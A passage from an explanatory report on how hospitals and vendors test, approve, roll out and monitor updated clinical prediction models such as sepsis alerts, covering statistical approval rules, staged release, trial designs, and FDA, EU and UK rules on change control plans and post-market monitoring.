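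The clinical test measured net benefit at a 20% threshold on 12 retrospective tasks from six sources, with 200 repetitions of each. Of the updates that the simple rule accepted, 20.0% were false improvements, compared with none of the 1,199 that BRIDGE accepted.

This result is weaker evidence about acute care than it seems. All 453 false improvements came from two national health surveys, in tasks such as identifying people who report having had a stroke. In the tasks that predicted death in intensive care and death from COVID-19, the simple rule accepted no false improvements, so BRIDGE had none to remove. When Sunaryono compared the six sources instead of the 12 tasks, the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). The difference also depended on the measure, and with balanced accuracy the rates were 0.3% for the simple rule and 0.4% for BRIDGE. The net-benefit analysis was a second attempt,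 made after a run with another measure on the same tasks failed the criterion set in advance.

The starting model was also easy to improve on because it flagged patients at a predicted risk of 50%, although the clinical threshold was 20%. Many updates could do better simply by flagging more people. The updates that BRIDGE accepted raised the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding about 91 true positives and 197 false positives. This increased net benefit, but staff would have about four times as many patients to check.

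Sunaryono counts ties as false improvements because replacing a model takes resources even when it does no harm, so some of the 20% were harmless. BRIDGE also rejects useful updates. Per 100 decisions on the clinical tasks, it accepted 50 updates that truly gained more than half a point, compared with 62 for the simple rule. On 11 non-clinical datasets, it accepted 25, compared with 60. If the current model is getting worse, each such rejection keeps patients on it for longer.

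Much of the protection against false improvements comes from choosing the new version on one part of the data and testing it once on another, which needs no special software. In the clinical tasks, this method accepted no false improvements, and neither did BRIDGE. It accepted 41 to 46 updates per 100 decisions, compared with 50 for BRIDGE. Neither method accounts for changes in patients after the decision, and the error rates for BRIDGE apply to single decisions, not to a series of updates to one model.

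### How small losses add up

Hospitals often tolerate a small loss on one measure in exchange for a gain on another. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated a rule that approves an update if it improves either sensitivity or specificity and lowers the other by no more than 5 points. The simulated developer proposed versions that each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, switching the two measures each time. Each version was acceptable compared with the one before, but both measures fell by 1.25 points every two updates. Researchers call this gradual loss bio-creep, a term from drug trials that compare each new drug only with the last one approved.

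| Each new version has to be acceptable compared with | Updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the hospital never updates) | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| The latest approved version | 9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| The original version | 1 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Every version approved so far | 1 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing each new version only with the original stopped the decline here, but it does not prevent the loss of later improvements. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The final sensitivity was 75% under the rule that compared new versions only with the original, and 80% under the rule that compared them with every approved version.

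That last rule is the basis of two policies by Feng and colleagues. The first limits the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window of W periods:

E[bad approvals in the last W periods] ≤ α

A bad approval is a version that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved one. In the simulations α was 0.2 and W was 15. Each new test uses up part of the allowance, which becomes available again once the test has left the window. The second policy gives more room to developers who deliver clear improvements:

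E[bad approvals] / E[1 + new benchmarks] ≤ α

A new benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark, so proven progress permits more approvals.

Both policies need new patients with known outcomes in every period, usually 200 or more in the simulations. They also delay good updates. When the developer retrained on a growing dataset, sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the simulation under the first policy and 92.2% when the hospital approved every update, although both ended at about 95%. The guarantees also depend on the better of two versions staying better. When the ranking of versions changed over time, sensitivity averaged 68.7% under the first policy, lower than the 71.2% without any updates.

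### Using the same test patients again

A small intensive care unit cannot collect a new test set for every update, but reusing the old one can lead it to approve worse versions. In simulations from *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), a developer proposed 50 versions, all worse than the original, and used each approval or refusal to decide what to try next. The hospital tested each version on the same 100 records with an ordinary significance test at the 10% level, and it approved at least one worse version in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the hospital concluded that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

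One remedy is to tell the developer only whether the hospital approved each version, not its score. This limits how much the developer can learn about the test patients, and it makes it possible to count every version that might be tested. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions (one for each answer to the first), four possible third versions, and so on, which gives 2ᵀ − 1 possible tests for T updates, or 32,767 for 15 updates. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among these tests keeps the chance of approving even one bad version below 10%, but each test becomes so strict that few good versions pass.

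Feng and colleagues' methods recover much of the statistical power lost by dividing the error allowance equally among tests. When a version passes, its share of the allowance moves to later tests. The methods also account for the similarity of successive versions to each other, or to an update plan the developer wrote beforehand. With 800 test records and 15 possible updates, equal division approved two updates on average, and the approved models reached an AUROC of 0.75. The best method approved 5.5 on average and reached 0.80.

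Another experiment applied the methods to a model that warns of low blood pressure in intensive care 30 minutes ahead, reusing 500 admissions to judge 15 updates. The methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Each update had to raise the AUROC and keep the average predicted risk within 5 percentage points of the observed rate. That tolerance would be too loose for sepsis, because at a 7% event rate it would accept predictions averaging nearly 12%. The guarantee covers the population that the 500 admissions came from, so a hospital should replace the test set when its patients or record system change.

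### When the patients keep changing

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, drops the assumption of a stable population. The method runs several approval rules side by side, from approving everything to demanding strict tests, and gives more weight to those that have done well:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × recent loss)

Here λ controls how fast the weights change. The system can also give no prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty that the hospital sets in advance. If the patient population changes no faster than a stated limit, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a margin. In the simulations the margin was 60% of the penalty, so the system could meet the guarantee and still do noticeably worse than if it never gave a prediction.

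On ten years of intensive-care records from Boston, the loss of a model that predicted death and was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10. When the model was retrained every quarter, approving every new version gave an average loss of 0.075. Feng's method gave about 0.08, similar to repeated ordinary tests. The database's random date shifts probably hid some of the real change, so this was an easy test. Feng's method needs correct outcomes for a sample of patients in every period.

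### From the test set to the ward

Statistical approval of a new version uses only stored data. The sequence below adds checks that a hospital can make only on current patients. This sequence is based more on reasoning than on trials comparing release methods.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Locked test set of recent patients | Worse ranking, calibration or net benefit | The gain is within chance or below a margin set in advance |
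| Subgroup checks | Losses hidden by the average | A group loses more true alerts than the hospital agreed to accept |
| Silent running beside the old version | Late or missing inputs, a different number of alerts | Many patients get no score, or their alerts change without a clear reason |
| Release in one unit | Workload and how staff respond | Staff ignore the alerts or cannot keep up |
| Release everywhere, with the old version on standby | Slower problems | An alarm agreed in advance goes off |

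The test patients should come from the latest months with known outcomes, after the last patient used for training. The hospital should score both versions on the same patients, so that the comparison depends only on patients for whom the versions disagree. Suppose the old version catches 320 of 400 sepsis cases. The new one misses 14 of those and catches 26 others, for a total of 332. Sensitivity rises by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Testing each version on a separate group of 400 cases would give a margin of more than 5 points.

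An update can improve average performance and still do worse for some subgroups, as Feng and colleagues warn in their review of clinical AI monitoring and as happened when blood tests were added to the admission model. In a subgroup with only 40 cases, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 80% is about 12 percentage points, so requiring statistical proof of harm before rejecting an update would let large losses through. Staff can instead read the charts of patients who would lose an alert and check how many of the old version's correct patient rankings the update reverses.

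The new version can run silently beside the old one, much as in the first validation at a new site, but the old version's alerts are still changing care, which biases the comparison. Suppose that 100 patients would develop sepsis without an alert. The old version flags 80 of them, and treatment prevents half of those cases, so the records show 60 cases, of which the old version flagged 40 (67%). The new version also flags 80 of the 100, including 70 of the same patients and 10 whom the old one missed, so it flags 35 + 10 = 45 of the 60 recorded cases (75%). The two versions are equally good, but the new one looks 8 points better because no treatment followed its own alerts. Testing on stored records from a period with live alerts has the same bias. Reviewers who do not know which version raised an alert can judge whether it was justified at the time. If the versions disagree on 5% of patients,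 a department with 200 arrivals a day has about ten such charts a day and can review a sample.

The new version should first run in one unit until there are enough cases to evaluate it, rather than for a fixed number of weeks. At 200 patients a day with a 7% sepsis rate, two weeks are enough to detect a large calibration error but not a loss of a few percentage points in sensitivity. The unit should be typical of the others.

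If a new version causes problems, the hospital can roll back to the old one, provided that it still runs and receives its inputs and that someone on duty has the authority to switch. The hospital should write down in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as a doubling of alerts per shift or a set share of missing scores. If the hospital updated the model because the laboratory replaced a test or the record system changed its codes, the old version will process the new data incorrectly, so the hospital will have to use a simpler score or turn off alerts instead. Storing the version number with every score lets staff trace which patients a faulty version affected.

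### Do patients benefit from a model that keeps changing?

A new version can predict better without improving patients' outcomes, but a trial of each version is rarely practical. Suppose that 7% of emergency patients have sepsis, an alert detects 80% of these cases, and early treatment lowers the detected patients' risk of death from 15% to 10%. Compared with no alert, this prevents 0.07 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.28 deaths per 100 patients. If 2% of all patients die, a trial needs about 39,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Enrolling both groups would take about 13 months at 200 patients a day. A new version that detects 83% of cases would prevent only about one more death per 10,000 patients than the old version, so a trial comparing the two would need about 28 million patients in each group.

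A hospital can randomise the whole programme instead of each version. It randomly assigns patients to alerts from whichever version is in use or to no alerts, and updates the model under rules written before the trial starts. Both groups arrive in the same weeks, so a new virus or treatment affects them equally. The trial measures the average benefit of an alert system that keeps changing, not of any one version. The group without alerts also serves as a hold-out set for retraining, with the same ethical limits as other hold-out sets. Nurses who learn from the alerts may start to treat both groups alike, which shrinks the measured difference.

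Randomising the order in which units receive the alerts reduces that problem and fits a staged release. Each unit starts without the alerts and switches to them on a random date, and the analysis compares units that have switched with those that have not. This design needs more patients and several units, and the analysis has to separate the alert's effect from changes over time.

When randomisation is impossible, a regression discontinuity design can compare patients just above the alert threshold, who receive the intervention, with patients just below it, who do not. The two groups are otherwise nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold estimates the intervention's effect. The usual design requires a fixed model and threshold, but *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025)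 extends it to models and thresholds that change.

The researchers calculate the score that each patient would have received under every version and threshold used so far. Suppose two patients would both have scored 19% under January's model, when the threshold was 15%, and 17% under June's, when it was 18%. The one who came in January received the intervention and the one who came in June did not, so the difference in their outcomes is evidence of its effect. Successive versions usually give similar scores, so the researchers compress each patient's list of scores into a few components. They then estimate outcomes with and without the intervention for patients with similar lists, and average the results over patients whose current scores are near a given value.

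So far the evidence comes from simulated programmes to prevent cardiovascular disease. In one, the system referred patients to preventive care and adjusted the referral threshold after every 100 patients so that about 30% qualified, which raised the threshold from 10% to about 18%. After 3,000 patients, referral was estimated to raise attendance by 24.0 percentage points at the threshold (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), compared with a true effect of 24.7. In another, a drug lowered cholesterol by an estimated 2.0 mg/dL (1.0 to 3.1), compared with a true reduction of 1.7. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues also report accurate estimates when the model itself changed, for example when it was recalibrated or race was removed as an input.

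Several of the assumptions would be hard to meet in an emergency department. The design estimates the effect only at the threshold, so it provides little information about the sickest patients. It assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, but a nurse who answers one alert has less time for the next patient. It also assumes that the mix of patients and their response to treatment stay the same throughout. In the January and June example, a winter virus could produce the same difference as the intervention, and such changes are a main reason for updating a model. The method also requires every past version in working order, along with the inputs each would have used, so a hospital that overwrites its old model at each update cannot run this analysis later.

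## Who may change a model in use, and who has to watch it?

Even after a hospital has tested a new version, permission to install it depends on whether the model is legally a medical device, who makes the change, and whether the regulator agreed to it in advance. Monitoring the model afterwards is mostly the manufacturer's legal duty, but the hospital holds most of the data needed to do it.

### Is a sepsis alert a medical device?

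In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to help diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals such as a heart trace, or runs of repeated readings.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
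3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists sepsis alerts among its examples of regulated devices because they give a specific diagnostic output and support time-critical decisions. FDA reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions have too little time to check the basis for an alert, and that people rely more on automated advice under time pressure. A system that checks hourly pulse and oxygen readings for deterioration is also a device.

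FDA oversight can depend on how far ahead the software predicts. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking, weight and one blood test. FDA's oversight does apply if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

FDA's January 2026 guidance is looser than the previous version. According to the National Law Review, software no longer fails the third condition just because it supports time-critical decisions, and FDA now tolerates some software that offers only one recommendation. Neither change exempts a sepsis alert, which still fails the fourth condition.

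This scheme is a poor fit for models that a hospital builds for its own patients, such as the San Diego team's COMPOSER. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks the law should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* support his plan.

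### What does a change plan allow?

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a law of December 2022, FDA has been able to authorise such changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, describes three parts:

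- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or people will carry it out, and whether every hospital gets the same version.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed in advance, and inform users.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

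A plan can cover retraining on new data of the same kind, new sources for an existing input, a limited number of new inputs, and better performance in a subgroup the device already serves. The device must keep its intended use. FDA will consider plans in which the software updates itself, but it sees these as more complex and suggests limiting how much the model may change.

FDA expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. This guards against bio-creep, though less strictly than comparing it with every approved version would. If a new version fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install that version.

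FDA's guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its authorised plan. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can then seek a seizure or an injunction.

### A plan for quarterly recalibration

Suppose a developer has a sepsis alert authorised for adults in emergency departments and wants to recalibrate it every quarter at each hospital. A department with 200 patients a day, 3% of them with sepsis, sees about 540 sepsis cases a quarter. The numbers below are illustrative, and FDA does not prescribe them.

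| Part of the plan | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Change | A new intercept and slope for each hospital every quarter, with all other weights fixed |
| Limits | The slope stays between 0.7 and 1.3, and the intercept within 0.8 of the authorised version; anything larger stops the update and starts an investigation |
| Data | The first two months of the quarter for fitting (about 360 cases) and the third for testing (about 180) |
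| Outcome | Sepsis-3, which the same software works out from the records every time |
| Acceptance | An O/E ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 in the test month, and net benefit at the 10% threshold no worse than that of the original and current versions |
| Small hospitals | No update in a quarter with too few cases |
| Release | Silent running, notice to staff, a version number beside each score, and a way back to the old version |

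The tolerance on the O/E ratio cannot be much tighter than 0.8 to 1.2. With 180 cases in the test month and 360 in the data used for the fit, a sound recalibration would fall outside this range by chance about 3% of the time. With limits of 0.9 and 1.1, it would do so more than a quarter of the time.

An acceptance test based on sensitivity could also block a correct recalibration. In FDA's intensive-care example, a manufacturer retrains an alarm to reduce false alarms and promises that sensitivity will stay within a set margin of the original. If a sepsis model had the same test and sepsis became half as common, as in the earlier example, the correct recalibration would multiply every patient's odds by 0.48. A patient would then need an old score of about 19% to reach the 10% threshold. Alerts would stop for patients who scored between 10% and 19%, and sensitivity would fall even though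 the probabilities were now right. Testing net benefit instead avoids this problem. Alternatively, the plan can let the threshold move to hold sensitivity steady, but this produces more false alerts for each true one.

Even within the limits on the intercept, a feedback loop can remove a useful alert. An intercept change of −0.8 lowers a predicted risk of 40% to 23%, so an alert set at 30% would no longer fire. The developer would also need to log which alerts led to treatment, or hide scores from a small random group, and describe this in the plan's data section.

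Some later changes would fall outside this plan:

| What the developer later wants | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Skip a quarter | No, a manufacturer need not use its plan |
| Change the laboratory feed without affecting how the device performs | Probably not, but the manufacturer has to document it |
| Define sepsis differently when judging outcomes | Very likely |
| Retrain all the weights | Very likely, because the plan covers only two numbers |
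| Add a blood test as an input | Likely, unless the plan named it |
| Claim that the alert predicts sepsis earlier than before | Yes |
| Use the alert for children | Almost certainly |

Two of FDA's examples show when a manufacturer needs a new submission after retraining a model. In one, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard, so it needs a new submission. In the other, a retrained intensive-care alarm turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can claim this.

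The developer could ask FDA to allow more, including full retraining. But FDA advises limiting a plan to a few specific changes, and a broader plan needs broader testing. Recalibration is easier to justify because, with a positive slope, it never changes how patients within a hospital rank by predicted risk.

### How many devices use these plans?

Few authorised AI-enabled devices have a change plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) gives a total of about 1,450 authorised devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The only available count of devices with change plans is a rough one from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, which found about 35 by mid-2024 and some 18 more since. Even if all of these used AI, they would make up under 4% of the total.

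Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, found that manufacturers had reported retraining fewer than 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices on new data. Bilionis and colleagues also point to a gap between what regulators now permit and what manufacturers do. The 2% figure leaves out models that hospitals run without FDA authorisation, so it is weak evidence of how often hospitals update their own models.

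FDA is still working out how to follow devices after launch. It evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that the device will then stay much the same. In September 2025 the agency asked for comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices. Congress then ordered FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee safety and performance after launch. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, says the new frameworks for real-world evaluation are still to come. FDA also hasn't finished its guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, and has put the final version on its B-list, the lower of its two priority groups.

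### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's medical device rules already require an independent body to certify most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. The Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI, a category that includes AI in devices needing such certification. Several of its provisions bear directly on updating:

- **Planned changes.** A manufacturer does not need a new assessment for changes to a continuously learning system if it specified them in the first one. For other systems, the Act's definition of a "substantial modification" also leaves out changes planned in the first assessment.
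- **Feedback loops.** Developers of systems that keep learning have to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. FDA's change plans have no equivalent rule.
- **Monitoring.** The manufacturer has to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The hospital has to monitor the system according to its instructions, report risks, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
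- **Changes by the hospital.** A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the manufacturer's duties.

The feedback clause covers systems that learn after launch. It less clearly covers a model that its developer recalibrates by hand each quarter, although the same feedback loop can arise.

In December 2026 the high-risk duties do not yet apply to a sepsis model certified as a medical device. The 2024 text set August 2027 as the start date for such devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on a separate list, for which the original date was August 2026 and the proposed date is December 2027. The duties therefore already apply to this software unless the postponement took effect, and its manufacturer should check the date in the current legal text.

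The Act does not apply in Great Britain, which regulates these models under its own device rules. Since June 2025, those rules have set more detailed requirements for how manufacturers monitor devices after sale. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British officials are considering new rules for generative AI and discussed them with American officials in October 2026.

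### What do hospitals do now?

Most American hospitals that use predictive models say they check them. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. About 65% of hospitals used such models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplies their record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in a larger hospital system were more likely to test.

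A later federal report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), found that the share of hospitals using predictive AI had risen to 71% in 2024, and that roughly four in five of those hospitals reported some evaluation after launch. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and "evaluation" can mean anything from a monthly calibration chart to one look at the alert counts. The answers also do not show whether a hospital checked its sepsis alert or only a model that predicts missed appointments.

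Monitoring by manufacturers looks weaker. In a review cited by Dolin and colleagues, only 9% of registered AI tools had a surveillance plan.

### How the work divides

| Task | Vendor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model | Gets authorisation and follows its plan | Sets what the vendor leaves open, such as the alert threshold |
| Testing a new version | Tests on patients from several hospitals | Runs it silently on its own patients |
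| Inputs | States what each input has to mean | Keeps the feeds working and reports new tests or codes |
| Outcomes | Fixes the definition of the event | Collects the outcomes and shares them |
| Watching performance | Pools results from all its customers | Watches missing inputs, alerts per shift and staff complaints |
| Faulty update | Keeps the old version available | Has someone on duty who can switch back |

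United States law requires many of the tasks in the vendor's column but few of those in the hospital's. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But when a sepsis alert fails to go off and the patient dies, the death appears to be caused by the disease, and staff may never suspect the software.

This division of responsibility fails when neither side knows what the other has changed. A vendor cannot see that a laboratory has changed its troponin test, and a hospital cannot see that the vendor has retrained its model. The hospital can best protect itself through its contract, by asking for notice before each update, a period with both versions running, performance figures for hospitals like its own, and the right to refuse or reverse the change. FDA prompts manufacturers to consider several of these points in their plans, including whether users may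 opt out and whether there is a plan to roll back. The manufacturer answers these questions, so a hospital may not have these rights.

A hospital that refuses an update stays on a version that the vendor may stop supporting, and the vendor has to watch several versions at once, each used on fewer patients.

### When a language model changes underneath

Some hospital software now uses a large language model, which may run on the servers of a company other than the software's vendor. For example, a sepsis system might use one to record whether nurses' notes mention a possible infection, and use that record as an input to its risk formula. If the company replaces the language model with a newer version, the same notes can produce a different input overnight, even though the formula is the same and neither the hospital nor the sepsis vendor has changed anything.

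A sepsis vendor can promise in a change plan only what it controls, so it needs a fixed version of the language model, a guaranteed period before that version is withdrawn, and a stored set of notes for comparing the old and new versions. If the two versions disagree on 4% of notes, a department that sees 200 patients a day, with one note each, will have eight disagreements a day, few enough for a nurse to read. The vendor should also test the sepsis scores, because a small change in one input may matter a great deal when a score is near the threshold.

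Regulators have not settled how to handle devices based on generative AI. By June 2026 FDA did not appear to have authorised any, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that covers risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. It drew more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes the advice as widely varied. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. By those criteria, a model that drafts a summary for a doctor to check would be judged much less risky than one that can start an order for antibiotics.

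### Should the duties be stricter?

The argument for stricter duties is that no one is required to look for a slow decline in a model's performance. The University of Michigan, for example, paused its sepsis alert only after nurses complained. If neither the manufacturer nor the hospital checks, a decline can go unreported. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that FDA identify the changes in law it would need to oversee AI devices properly. The Congressional Research Service notes that others think FDA's present powers are flexible enough.

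The strongest objection to a uniform duty is that some small hospitals could not meet it. The small intensive care unit in the earlier example would need more than three years of data to detect a one-fifth fall in the O/E ratio, so it could not prove its model's accuracy every year, however hard its staff worked. If the law required annual proof, the unit would either file reports that mean little or switch the model off. Nong and colleagues' finding about profit margins suggests that such a rule would fall hardest on hospitals that already test least.

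Having the vendor do the statistical work removes much of this difficulty. Fifty such units, with 60 expected deaths each a year, would have 3,000 in total, so a vendor that received their outcomes could run the same check in less than a month. The hospitals would only have to send the data, which takes little work for deaths in hospital. But pooling can hide a problem in a single unit. If the O/E ratio fell to 0.5 in one of the fifty units, the pooled ratio would fall only to 0.99. The vendor would also need to look at each unit separately, and each unit would still have to run the simple checks that need few patients.

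A duty on vendors would not cover models that hospitals build themselves. The academic centres that build them usually have enough patients and analysts to do their own monitoring, so the objection about small hospitals is weak for them. If a centre passes its model to a smaller neighbouring hospital, the objection becomes strong again, and the centre should take on the vendor's share of the work.
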